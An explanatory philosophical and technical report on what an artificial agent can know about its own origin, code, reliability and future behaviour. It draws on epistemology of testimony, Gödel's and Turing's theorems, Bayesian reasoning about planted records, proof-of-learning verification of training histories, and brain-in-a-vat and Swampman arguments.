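# Whether an artificial agent can know facts about its own origin, and the limits of machine self-knowledge

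## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An artificial agent's self-knowledge is what it can know about how it came to exist, which program it is, whether its reasoning is sound and what it will do. Philosophers have long asked what anyone can know about their own past. Since the 1930s logicians have proved theorems about what a machine or a formal system can establish about itself, and researchers now run experiments on language models' descriptions of their own origin and behaviour. People often mistake a limit on one kind of self-knowledge for a limit on another, but a single example is enough to show that the limits are different.

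Suppose a program starts up on a rented server to check invoices. It has a memory of earlier sessions. A text file in its directory names the firm that built it and gives a date in March. The program has permission to open its own files, including its source code. How did this program come to exist? Which program is it now? Can it trust its own reasoning? What will it do next?

A program's *origin* is the set of facts about who or what made it, when, by what process, from what material and for what purpose. Its *own code* is the code that produces everything it outputs or knows. Suppose two firms have invoice programs with exactly the same code. An engineer wrote the first by hand, and an automatic search found the second after trying millions of candidates. Each program can read every line of its code without learning which process produced it. A comment in the code crediting the engineer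 would appear in both programs, though it would be false in the second.

Conversely, a program can hold an accurate, well-kept record of how it was made but be unable to read its own code because the firm keeps it encrypted. Most people are in this position. They know when they were born and who their parents are, but they could not write down how their brains work.

Reading the code may not settle whether the reasoning can be trusted. If the invoice program works from a list of tax rules and one of them is wrong, the code contains that rule but nothing to show that it is wrong. Even a program that never draws a false conclusion may be unable to tell whether it will approve the next invoice, because the invoice has not arrived. A program with shaky reasoning and unreadable code might still predict its own decisions rather well from memory, if for three years it has rejected every invoice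 without a tax number.

The four questions are related. For example, a purchase record may include a program's source code, and if the program is deterministic, its code and input together determine what it will do. But each connection needs its own argument.

### What it takes to know something

In this report, knowledge means true belief that is not true by luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) find it overwhelmingly plausible that nobody can know a falsehood. But the philosopher Hazlett has argued that "knows" does not require truth, because people say things like they "knew" Hillary Clinton would win in 2016. Most other philosophers treat such talk as exaggeration.

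Luck is harder to define. If the invoice program picks a builder at random from a list of a hundred firms and happens to be right, it has a true belief but not knowledge. Bertrand Russell made this distinction in 1912, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*. The traditional way to exclude lucky guesses is to define knowledge as justified true belief. But even a justified belief can be true by luck. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around the year 770, imagined a thirsty traveller who sees a mirage, walks towards it and finds real water there under a rock. Edmund Gettier made cases of this sort famous in 1963. The invoice program could easily be in one. Suppose an installer mistakenly pasted in the description of a different product that happened to come from the same firm. The program's belief about its builder would be reasonable, but true only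 by luck.

Philosophers have tried to repair the definition, for instance by requiring that the believer not infer the belief from anything false. This handles the pasted description, but not the case of a man who sees a robot dog that looks exactly like a real one in a field and believes that there is a dog there, when a real dog is lying out of sight nearby. He hasn't inferred his belief from anything false, but it is true only by luck. No repair has won wide acceptance.

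One part of this quarrel, between process reliabilists and internalists, matters for machines. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. Internalists hold that justification depends only on states internal to the believer, such as its evidence. If a careful installer always gets the builder's name right, a reliabilist can say that the program knows its builder from the text file, even if the program cannot check the file. An internalist will ask what evidence the program itself has that the file is accurate.

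Logicians leave justification aside and work with an operator, K. Write Kφ for "the agent knows that φ", where φ is any sentence. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, adds K to the language of arithmetic and gives it these axioms:

- Kφ, whenever φ is a truth of logic.
- K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ). An agent that knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, knows ψ. Together with knowledge of logical truths, this makes the agent's knowledge closed under logic.
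- Kφ → φ. Whatever the agent knows is true. This property is called *factivity*.
- Kφ → KKφ. If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.

Philosophers argue most about the KK principle, Kφ → KKφ. Colin Radford described a quiz contestant, Albert, who answers that Elizabeth I died in 1603. Albert thinks he is guessing, but he once learned the date and never forgot it. If Albert does know the date, he seems not to know that he knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* describes a weaker version, in which someone who knows something is only in a position to know that they know it.

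The axioms don't mention justification or luck, so any set of sentences that obeys them counts as knowledge, however the agent acquired it. An impossibility proof about K therefore also applies to knowledge in the fuller sense, provided that fuller knowledge obeys the axioms too. Possibility proofs are weaker evidence, since a machine may "know" a sentence in the logician's sense only because its maker put it there.

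### Programs, their numbers and the sets they list

Proving anything about what programs can know requires an exact definition of a program. The usual one is Alan Turing's, from 1936. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At every step, the current state and the symbol under the machine's head determine what the machine prints, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two states. In state 1, the machine leaves the square blank, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2, it prints a mark, moves right and returns to state 1. Starting from an empty tape, it alternates blanks and marks forever. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that any problem solvable by a mechanical method is solvable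 by a Turing machine.

A machine's rules are text, and text can be converted into digits. Turing wrote each rule in a seven-letter alphabet and replaced each letter with a digit from 1 to 7. The rule for state 1 above becomes 731335311. Joining the digits of all the rules gives a single number unique to that machine, which logicians call the program's number. Turing also designed a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and does whatever that machine would do. Programs can therefore be data for other programs, and by the recursion theorem a program can even work with its own number.

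Some programs print a list, possibly an endless one, instead of giving a final answer. A set is *recursively enumerable* if some program can list its members this way, and W_e is the set that program number e lists. Listing a set is easier than deciding it, which means answering yes or no for any candidate. For example, a program can list the machines that will at some point print a 0. It runs the first machine for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, and writes down a machine's number when that machine prints a 0. Every machine in the set eventually appears on the list. But the procedure never gives a "no" for a machine that has not yet printed a 0, and Turing proved that no other method can decide every case.

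Formulas also have numbers, and ⌜φ⌝ stands for the number of the formula φ. This lets a list of numbers serve as a list of things known. In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, Alexander (2011) imagines asking a machine to recite everything it knows in the language of arithmetic with K added. If nothing disturbs the machine, the result is a recursively enumerable set, and Alexander identifies the machine with that set. A *knowing machine* is one whose set satisfies stated axioms of knowledge. The axioms in this paper don't include the KK principle, so doubts about that principle are not a reason to doubt the results.

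His simplest examples show that a machine can be factive without knowing it. A machine that lists nothing is factive, because it never lists a falsehood. A machine that lists every formula is not factive, because its list includes 0 ≠ 0. A third machine lists exactly the consequences of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It is factive, since everything on its list is true, but it does not know that it is factive, because its list does not contain every sentence of the form Kφ → φ.

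Knowing one's own code also has an exact sense here. The machine has to know, for each sentence φ, that Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e, meaning that it knows φ exactly if program number e lists φ. The program on the machine's disk could still be a different one with the same output, because adding a useless state to a program changes its number but not its list. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) likewise has separate definitions for knowing that an agent is truthful and knowing codes for it. These correspond to two of the invoice program's questions, whether it can trust its reasoning and which program it is.

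### The diagonal lemma and Gödel's theorems

Kurt Gödel's theorems concern formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a mechanical check can settle whether any given line is an axiom or follows by a rule. Let F be a consistent system with enough arithmetic in it, and let A(x) be any formula with one gap, x, such as "x is even" or "program number e never lists x". The *diagonal lemma* states that one can mechanically construct a sentence D for which F proves

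D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

D and the claim that D's own number has the property A stand or fall together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes how to put a formula's number into that same formula. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence made by putting the number x into the gap in formula number x has a number with the property A". B(x) also has a gap, marked by x, and a number, say k. Putting k into the gap gives the sentence B(k), which we can call D. D is about the sentence made by putting k into the gap in formula number k, which is D itself.

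Writers often describe D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* advises caution here, because the lemma guarantees only that D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same truth-value, not the same meaning. The same truth-value is still enough to limit what a program can list. Let A(x) be "program number e never lists x". The lemma then gives a sentence that is true exactly if program e never lists it. If e lists only truths, it cannot list this sentence, so the sentence is a truth that e misses. A proof of this general type, called a *diagonal argument*, builds a case that does the opposite of whatever a supposedly universal method outputs for it.

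A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and complete if it always proves one or the other. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser in 1936, shows that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete. The undecided sentence is unprovable only relative to that system. Adding it as an axiom gives a new system that proves it, though the new system will have an undecided sentence of its own. Some weaker theories are complete, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

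The second incompleteness theorem says that no consistent formal system containing elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, where "consistency" is an arithmetical sentence to the effect that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Mathematicians can still prove the system's consistency by other means, often easily. The result also depends on how the consistency sentence is worded. A system can prove its own "consistency" under Rosser's unusual definition of provability, which picks out exactly the same theorems as the ordinary one if the system is consistent. Löb's theorem extends the restriction from consistency to statements that a particular sentence is true if the system can prove it.

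### What the theorems idealise

Nobody can build the machines that these theorems describe. A Turing machine has an endless tape and unlimited time, and some functions it can compute would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Turing deliberately left these limits out of his model so that a function would not count as uncomputable just because computing it takes too much memory or time.

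A real computer cannot compute anything that an ideal machine cannot, and it may also fail at tasks the ideal machine can do. But Turing ruled out only a single method that answers correctly for every machine. A real program may have to handle only a few thousand cases while it is in use, so a table could store all the answers it needs, if someone could fill it in correctly.

The other idealisation is that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If such an agent knows the axioms of arithmetic, it also knows every theorem of arithmetic, including those whose shortest proofs would fill a library. The online text *Epistemic Logic* offers two ways to interpret K that accommodate this. K can stand for the knowledge of an idealised agent with unlimited logical powers, or for implicit knowledge, meaning whatever follows from what an ordinary agent knows, whether or not the agent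 has inferred it.

The invoice program fits these assumptions poorly. It times out, it may contradict itself, and it may have a tax rate wrong, in which case its beliefs are not factive. It also reads new mail all day, so it does not list its knowledge undisturbed. A theorem does not apply to a system that breaks an assumption the theorem needs, although reasoning badly does not help the system know itself. Anyone who cites a theorem against a real program should therefore first check which assumptions the proof uses and whether the program meets them.

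The theorems don't help establish the program's origin, because their language has symbols for numbers, addition, multiplication and knowledge but none for firms or dates. Whether the invoice program came in March from the firm named in its text file is a question of historical evidence.

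## Learning about one's own making from testimony, records and traces

Nobody can witness their own beginning, because a witness has to exist before the event. In *The Confessions of St. Augustin In Thirteen Books*, written around the year 400, the bishop Augustine admitted that he did not know where he had come from and relied on what he had heard from his parents. He later lists things he believes on other people's word, such as historical events and cities he has never seen. The list ends with his parentage, of which he was completely sure, although he could not have known it "otherwise than by hearsay", in the translation hosted by the Bibliothek der Kirchenväter, an online library of early Christian writing.

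The invoice program is in much the same position. It can keep a log from the moment it starts, and if the firm updates it in June, the log may cover the update. But the log cannot cover how the program was originally made. To learn about that, the program has to rely on what people tell it, records somebody else kept, and any traces the process left in the program itself.

### The maker's word

Most philosophers agree that testimony gives knowledge (Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*), but they disagree about how and when it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons cannot rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, think a hearer may believe a speaker unless there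 is reason for doubt.

Suppose the firm tells the invoice program that one of its engineers wrote it in March. A reductionist will ask what independent reasons the program has to trust the firm. It may have some if, over three years, it has compared the firm's statements about tax rates with what the tax office charged. But Elizabeth Fricker has objected to treating testimony as a single category, since people can be reliable about their own taste in music and unreliable about politics. Even if the firm is careful about tax rates, it may be careless about where it got its software, or have a reason to lie about it. The program has no record of the firm's reliability on that subject. If it looks the firm up in a trade register, it is relying on testimony again.

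Critics of reductionism point to three-year-olds, who have not lived long enough to check what their parents tell them but surely learn from it. Fricker answered by exempting children while they are still developing and holding adults to the stricter rule. A newly started program is in a similar position to the child, but if it starts with the contents of a million documents, it is hard to say which rule should apply, because the program is hardly naive and yet other people wrote all of those documents.

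Non-reductionism makes knowledge of one's origin much easier to get, too easy according to its critics. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no reason to doubt the report, but it would be irrational to believe it. An unsigned text file in a program's directory is rather like this notebook. Reid defended trust on the grounds that people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe what they hear and to sense when a speaker is untrustworthy. A program has the last two tendencies only if its maker gave them to it, and when the testimony is about the program's origin, the maker is also the speaker.

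In another of Lackey's cases, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn. Lackey argues that Quinn does not know this, because he would have believed it even if he had massive evidence that Kevin was lying. A program built to accept whatever its maker tells it is in the same position. Even if the maker knows the program's origin and reports it truthfully, on Lackey's argument the program does not know it. A reliabilist could disagree, provided the maker's reports are nearly always true. But makers can also implant falsehoods, as researchers have done with language models.

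Lackey argues against the transmission view, on which a hearer can learn something from a speaker only if the speaker knows it. In her counterexample, a creationist named Stella teaches her class about human evolution from textbooks without believing any of it, and her pupils seem to learn it anyway. If they do, a technical writer who accurately copies the firm's build records while privately thinking them mistaken can still give the program knowledge of its origin.

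On the inheritance view, a listener's belief rests on the speaker's own evidence, such as an engineer's memory of writing the code. In the encyclopedia's objection, two detectives each report that there was exactly one thief, but one has evidence that it was Steph and the other has evidence that it was Seth. The listener seems justified in believing that there was one thief, although the inherited evidence conflicts. The same could happen to a program if two engineers report that there was a single training run but have different runs in mind.

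On the assurance view, a speaker who tells someone something gives them a guarantee, and that guarantee justifies the belief. A note that an installer wrote for technicians would then give the program no such justification, because the installer never addressed the program. But an eavesdropper who judges speakers equally well seems no worse off than the person addressed. If so, the note's intended reader matters little compared with whether the installer was in a position to know and whether they had a reason to mislead.

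### When different pasts lead to the same present

An agent that doubts its maker's word can examine itself for traces of how it was made. The difficulty is *underdetermination*, meaning the available evidence fits several incompatible histories equally well.

Suppose a machine has two registers, A and B, which each hold one digit. Its only instruction copies A into B. If A starts at 7 and B at 3, both end at 7. The result would be the same whatever digit B started with, so ten different starting states lead to the same final state. Someone who knows the instruction can work out from the final state that A started at 7, but they cannot recover B's old value by inspecting the machine, because the instruction overwrote it.

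More generally, let f be the rule that takes each state of a machine to the next. The present state s fixes the previous state if exactly one state p has f(p) = s. If f merges two or more states into s, then s is consistent with each of them, and the previous state is underdetermined. A deterministic rule can merge states, as the copying machine's does. A machine that swaps A and B merges none, so if A and B now hold 3 and 7, they must have held 7 and 3 before.

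Adding a record helps, but only with further assumptions. Suppose the copying machine has a third register, C, and saves the old value of B there before overwriting B. If B held 3, the machine ends with 3 in C as a record. But an observer who doesn't know about the saving step cannot tell this machine from one in which C held 3 all along. The saving step also erases whatever C held before.

A neural network with access to its own *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, cannot assume that they also determine how it was trained. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights on batches of data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes the final weights as the nearly deterministic result of the training settings, the random seed and the sequence of data. Working backwards from the weights is harder because many sequences of training steps can connect the same starting weights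 to the same final weights, as Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) note in *Proof-of-Learning*. According to Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, it is an open problem in learning theory whether the final weights could ever guarantee a unique training path.

### Weighing a record that the maker could have planted

Histories that all fit the evidence may still differ in how strongly they predict it. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that an engineer wrote the invoice program, H₂ the hypothesis that an automatic search found it, and E a piece of evidence. In odds form, the rule is

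P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)].

The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is under H₁ than under H₂.

Suppose first that the evidence is the program's code, and that an engineer and a search were equally likely to produce exactly this code. The multiplier is 1. If the program thought an engineer four times as likely as a search before reading its code, it should think the same after reading every line. (If searches tend to produce more tangled code than engineers do, the multiplier is not 1, and reading the code helps.)

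Suppose the program finds a comment crediting an engineer, and that 90% of handwritten programs contain such a credit but only 1% of programs built by search do, perhaps because someone pasted it in by mistake. The credit is then 90 times as likely if an engineer wrote the program. If the odds were even before, they are now 90 to 1, which is a probability of about 98.9% that an engineer wrote it.

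This calculation assumes that nobody plants credits on purpose. Suppose instead that the maker of a search-built program deliberately adds a false credit with probability q. The probability of finding a credit in a search-built program rises from 0.01 to q + 0.01(1 − q), and the odds fall accordingly:

| Chance that the maker plants a false credit | Probability of a credit in a search-built program | Odds that an engineer wrote the program |
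|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 90 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.109 | 8.3 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.505 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

In the bottom row, the credit is slight evidence against an engineer, because dishonest makers always include it and honest makers forget it one time in ten.

More documents from the same maker can add only limited support for its account of an agent's origin. A maker willing to plant a false credit for an engineer can also plant a matching invoice, a diary and a photograph of the engineer. If the maker would plant the whole set with probability q when the account is false, the set is at most 1/q times as likely to appear when the account is true as when it is false. If q is 10%, no number of documents from that maker can multiply the odds that the account is true by more than ten. A copy that a customer archived could raise the odds further, because faking it would take the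 customer's help.

The rule also needs starting odds. The program presumably bases these on what it has learned from people about how firms usually make software.

### Russell's hypothesis and Kripke's necessity of origin

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell pointed out that, as far as logic goes, the world could have sprung into existence five minutes ago, with people who "remember" a past that never happened. Unlike the stories of a brain in a vat or a simulated world, this hypothesis can leave the present as it seems and change only the past. Russell used it to show that having a memory now does not logically require the remembered event to have happened. He did not take it seriously as an account of the world.

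No evidence can count against the hypothesis, because it predicts exactly the same present as the ordinary past does. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore always 1. Anyone who rejects the hypothesis must either have thought it improbable to begin with or think that knowledge does not require ruling it out.

Many philosophers give the second reply. In Fred Dretske's 1970 example, a visitor to a zoo sees a zebra. The visitor has done nothing to rule out a cleverly painted mule, but ordinarily we would still say they know it is a zebra. On this view, knowledge requires ruling out only the *relevant* alternatives, and a painted mule becomes relevant if, say, the zoo has a history of painting mules. Nobody has comparable grounds for suspecting that the world is five minutes old, so people can know that they had breakfast.

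The reply works less well for a program's own past. Technicians routinely copy a program to a new server together with its memory files, and someone could write those files by hand. The invoice program's memory files describe earlier sessions, but this installation may have begun five minutes ago. Because new installations are common in data centres, the program needs some evidence that it is not one, such as the server's start-up log, before it can claim to know that it ran those sessions.

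In lectures he gave in 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that a thing could not have had a different origin. Someone could have made a table from ice in the same shape as a particular wooden table, but it would have been a different table. Similarly, another couple might have had a daughter who became queen and looked just like Elizabeth II, but she would not have been Elizabeth. Even if a thing's origin is necessary in this way, it doesn't follow that the thing can work out its origin by pure reasoning.

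Even if an agent could not have had a different origin, it can't work out what its origin was by reasoning alone, because some necessary truths can't be known that way. Suppose someone seals a number in an envelope. If the number is prime, it is necessarily prime, but you have to open the envelope to find out whether it is. Kripke likewise argues that if this table came from a certain block of wood, it could not have come from anything else. Philosophical reflection may establish that conditional, but only evidence can establish that the table came from that block. An agent that accepts Kripke's view therefore still needs evidence to find out what its own origin was.

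Kripke's view is also about particular things, so it has to apply to a particular installed copy of a program rather than to the code. The two firms' invoice programs had identical code but different origins, so the code has no single origin that could be necessary to it.

### Checking a training history

A credit is weak evidence largely because a false one is easy to plant. Several groups have proposed training records that are harder to fake.

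*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses hashes to make the record of a network's training verifiable. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the string. The trainer hashes the data and the details of the procedure, combines the hashes in a tree until a single root hash remains, and signs the root with a private key. A verifier who later receives the materials can recompute the root and repeat the training. The signature shows that the holder of the key committed to this record and that nobody has changed it since. Repeating the training tests whether the recorded data and procedure produce the network's weights.

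Repeating all the training is expensive, and real hardware introduces small errors, so the result will rarely match exactly. Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning with both problems in mind. Each training step has the form

W_i = W_{i−1} − η∇L_{i−1},

where W stands for the weights, ∇L is the direction in which the error on the current batch of data rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings, the list of data in each batch and signatures of that data. The trainer then encrypts this log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes or timestamps it.

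The verifier checks the signature and then finds the largest changes between saved weights in each pass through the data. Changes in real training tend to be small, so a large one may indicate forgery. The verifier repeats only those stretches of training and accepts the log if the results fall within a set distance δ of the saved weights.

For an agent interested in its origin, the starting weights matter as much as the training steps. A thief could take a finished model, train it for a few more steps, log those steps accurately and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises a similar worry about a developer who trains first on private data and then on the data it has permission to use. To guard against such theft, Jia and colleagues require either a statistical test that the starting weights fit the random distribution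 the trainer claims, or a separate log for the earlier model. That log may in turn depend on a still earlier one. The probabilities of passing multiply, so a chain of five honest logs that each pass 90% of the time would pass only 59% of the time.

How much does a valid log prove? *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the formal definition. A log is valid if every step satisfies

d(θ_{i+1}, g(θ_i, x_i)) ≤ ε,

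where θ_i is the weights at step i, x_i is the data used, g is the training rule, d measures distance and ε is the tolerance. Nothing in this condition requires anyone to have carried out the steps. A valid log describes a way the weights *could* have come about, and there may be many such ways. To treat it as evidence of what happened, Jia and colleagues needed a further claim, that constructing a false log would take at least as much work as honest training.

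That claim did not hold up. Zhang and colleagues proposed choosing a series of fake checkpoints so close together that every step falls within the tolerance, then altering the training data so that it barely moves the weights. Fang and colleagues found that this attack depended on loose settings. In one experiment the forger had assumed 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%, although the verifier is supposed to choose those numbers. When they reduced both numbers tenfold, the attack failed. But they then built their own attacks, which worked across different settings with a fraction of the computation. One weakness was that the verifier checks only some of the steps, and a forger can influence which ones. They concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training works.

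These attacks assume a forger who has the finished model but not the record of its training. A maker who wants to mislead its own model is better placed, because it has the real record and can edit it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the trainer's honesty directly. It defines a proof of training data as any procedure by which a trainer can convince a verifier of what data produced a set of weights. In one method, the trainer commits to a random seed in advance, so it cannot pick a convenient one afterwards. Another relies on models temporarily overfitting to data they have just been trained on, which lets a verifier test whether a particular item was in the training data. In experiments, the procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature. These results are good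 evidence that the procedures catch known forgeries, but they do not rule out a maker inventing a new one that succeeds.

### What an agent checking itself must already trust

A language model that receives its own training log and runs one of these checks must first know that the weights it is checking are the ones it is running on. It also needs the maker's genuine public key, which somebody must have given it. Finally, it has to trust the computer that repeats the training, because a maker who controls that computer can fake a match in every comparison.

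The model also needs the training data. In Jia and colleagues' method, if training makes E passes of S steps each and the verifier checks Q stretches of k steps per pass, the verifier must see an expected 1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E of the data. With 20 passes of 1,000 steps and five stretches of ten steps checked in each, the verifier repeats only 5% of the training but needs about 64% of the data. The model would have to trust whoever supplied the data, or at least the signatures on it.

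An outside auditor with its own computers can avoid some of these problems, but then the model learns the result from the auditor's testimony. The check can still be worth running. If the difficulty of forging a log cuts the chance of a planted record from one in ten to one in a thousand, the record can multiply the odds by up to 1,000 instead of 10.

A model could learn from a perfect log what data and process produced it, and perhaps when, but not what it was made for. A firm that wanted to catch false invoices and a firm that wanted to learn how to write them could train the same model and produce the same log. To learn its purpose, the model would need the maker's testimony or other evidence of the maker's plans.

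### An agent that has lost every record

Rodolfo Silva's Model of Self-Referential Inference of Origin (MIARO) is self-published and not peer-reviewed. Its third phase concerns an artificial agent that has permanently lost contact with its creators and has no reliable records of its origin, so it must reason from its own structure. Silva argues that the agent's coherence may justify a stable belief that someone made it intentionally, but that its origin would remain underdetermined. He also thinks such an agent might form myth-like pictures of its creators, as a rational response to missing information rather than an act of faith. In an epilogue, he extends the claim to highly rational systems with complete internal coherence, which he thinks could never fully reconstruct their origin.

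The copying machine supports Silva's claim about underdetermination in cases where the process of making the agent overwrote something, since the old value of B cannot be recovered by reasoning. But Silva's conclusion does not follow from lost records alone. The swapping machine keeps no log, yet it could recover its past by running its rule backwards if it knew the rule and how many steps it had taken. It would need the number of steps because an odd number of swaps and an even number lead back to different starting points. A real agent is unlikely to know all this about itself, so Silva's conclusion is still plausible in practice.

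His claim about intentional origin is weaker. Coherence is evidence of an intentional maker only if it is more likely with such a maker than without one. Any process that discards incoherent candidates will also leave coherent ones, whether or not anyone intended the result. An agent that had lost the records of its own making but remembered how other programs come about would have better evidence. It could be fairly confident that people had made it without knowing who they were.

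## Whether reflection alone can rule out an origin

Some philosophers have argued that an agent that has lost its records can still rule out certain origins by reasoning alone. One group of arguments relies on the idea that words get their meaning from past dealings with the world. If so, an agent that means anything by its words must have had a suitable past. Another group concerns origins that would make the agent's reasoning unreliable. An agent that believed it had such an origin would have no reason to trust the thinking that led it to that belief.

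### A brain that has always been in a vat

In 1981 Hilary Putnam described a brain that has always been in a vat of nutrients, while a computer sends it the signals that a brain in a body would receive. It seems to the brain that it sees trees and has hands. The vat and the computer came into existence by chance. Putnam argued that we can work out that we are not in this position.

He relied on a causal constraint on reference. Nobody can refer to trees without some causal contact with trees, or with things in terms of which one could describe trees. The brain in the vat has never had any such contact with trees, brains or vats. Its word "tree" might refer to tree-like images, or to whatever in the computer causes its tree experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* gives a short version of the argument, which runs as follows if "brain in a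 vat" means one that has always been there:

1. If I am a brain in a vat, my word "brain" does not refer to brains.
2. My word "brain" refers to brains.
3. Therefore, I am not a brain in a vat.

Anyone who thinks that meaning depends only on what is in the head will reject the first premise. Those who accept the causal constraint still face a difficulty. If I don't know whether I am in a vat, I don't know which language I am speaking, but in either language I can truly say that my word "brain" refers to brains. So, by reflection alone, I should conclude that my word "brain" refers to brains even if I am in a vat, which contradicts the first premise. Bob Hale objected on similar grounds that anyone who asserts a premise like this already assumes that they are outside the vat.

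Putnam said his argument was neither empirical nor a priori (knowable without evidence) but had elements of both. On this reading, we start with what we already believe about brains, computers and how people learn words, and find that we cannot fit the vat hypothesis into it. That is a reasonable way to argue, but it uses evidence about the world.

Anthony Brueckner objected in 1986 to a step like the second premise. A brain in a vat could also truly say "my word 'brain' refers to brains", but it would be expressing a different truth. David Christensen replied that we can know we are speaking our own language without knowing which language it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* grants that the sentence is true either way, but points out that the conclusion's meaning changes too. In the vat, "I am not a brain in a vat" would be a true statement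 about images or program features, even though the speaker was still in the vat.

Thomas Nagel thought that the worry would remain even after a successful argument. A sceptic who could no longer say "perhaps I am a brain in a vat" could instead say "perhaps I cannot even think the truth about what I am". Some philosophers reply that nobody who accepts the causal constraint can make sense of truths that we cannot think. Others think that we need only very general concepts to describe the predicament, such as those of a thinker, an object and reference.

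The argument fails for a brain that entered the vat recently. Suppose surgeons moved your brain there last night while you slept. You learned the words "brain" and "hand" by dealing with brains and hands for years, and the words keep their meanings at least for a while. If you spoke this morning, "I have hands" would be false and "I am a brain in a vat" would be true, so the first premise is false of you. Putnam and others rule out this case by citing the state of medical technology, which is ordinary evidence. A program cannot give that reply, because technicians can easily move it from a real office to a simulated one.

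Putnam's argument is also of little use to an artificial agent that learned its words from people. Kripke described how a name passes along a chain of speakers, which is how people today can refer to Aristotle. An agent that learns "data centre" from text by people who have visited data centres is plausibly at the end of such a chain. It could then correctly think that it is a program in a data centre, though it has never seen one. Putnam avoided this complication by supposing that his vat had no makers, but most origins that an artificial agent needs to consider involve makers who had a language.

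### Swampman and the need for a past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp, destroying his body nearby and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends in English and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson held that it does not recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and does not mean anything by the word "house", because it never learned the word. He could not see how it had any thoughts.

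If Davidson is right, a thinker seems to have a simple proof that it is not a newly formed Swampman. A Swampman has no thoughts at first, and I am thinking, so I am not a newly formed Swampman.

The claim that Swampman has no thoughts is much harder to defend than the claim that it recognises nobody. Remembering and recognising require a past, since nobody can remember an event that never happened to them, but doing a sum or feeling puzzled may not. Swampman's brain does everything Davidson's brain would have done, so philosophers who identify thinking with the brain's present workings will say that Swampman thinks from the first second.

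The other premise, "I am thinking", looks safer, but Swampman would utter the same sentence. A defender of Davidson can reply that nobody is fooled, because there is no thought behind Swampman's words, whereas anyone who wonders about the question is thinking. Even with this reply, the proof depends on the disputed claim that thought needs a past.

On Davidson's view, the proof works only for a short time. In a footnote he said he was not suggesting that an accidentally or artificially created object could not think. Swampman needs only time to acquire a suitable causal history. After enough conversations about houses, it will mean something by "house", and its thinking will no longer show that it did not begin in the swamp.

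### McKinsey's argument from introspection

If the content of a thought depends on the thinker's history, it seems that a thinker should be able to look inward and discover facts about that history. Michael McKinsey considered this absurd. His 1991 argument concerns Oscar, a character from an earlier thought experiment by Putnam. Oscar lives on Earth and has a physical duplicate on Twin Earth, where a different liquid looks and behaves like water. When each of them says "water", Putnam holds, they refer to different liquids, although they are alike inside. The view that the contents of thoughts depend partly on the world outside the thinker is called *content externalism*. McKinsey argued that externalists seem committed to three claims that cannot all be true:

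1. Oscar can know without empirical investigation that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. That he is thinking this conceptually implies E, a statement about his relations to objects or speakers around him.
3. Nobody can know E without empirical investigation.

Suppose E is the statement that Oscar or someone in his community has come across water. By the first two claims, Oscar could deduce E by sitting in a chair and noticing what he is thinking. McKinsey finds it no more credible that Garrison, who thinks that Donald is clueless, could discover by introspection that Donald exists. In *Forms of Externalism and Privileged Access*, he maintains that externalism is incompatible with the traditional principle that people have privileged access to their own thoughts.

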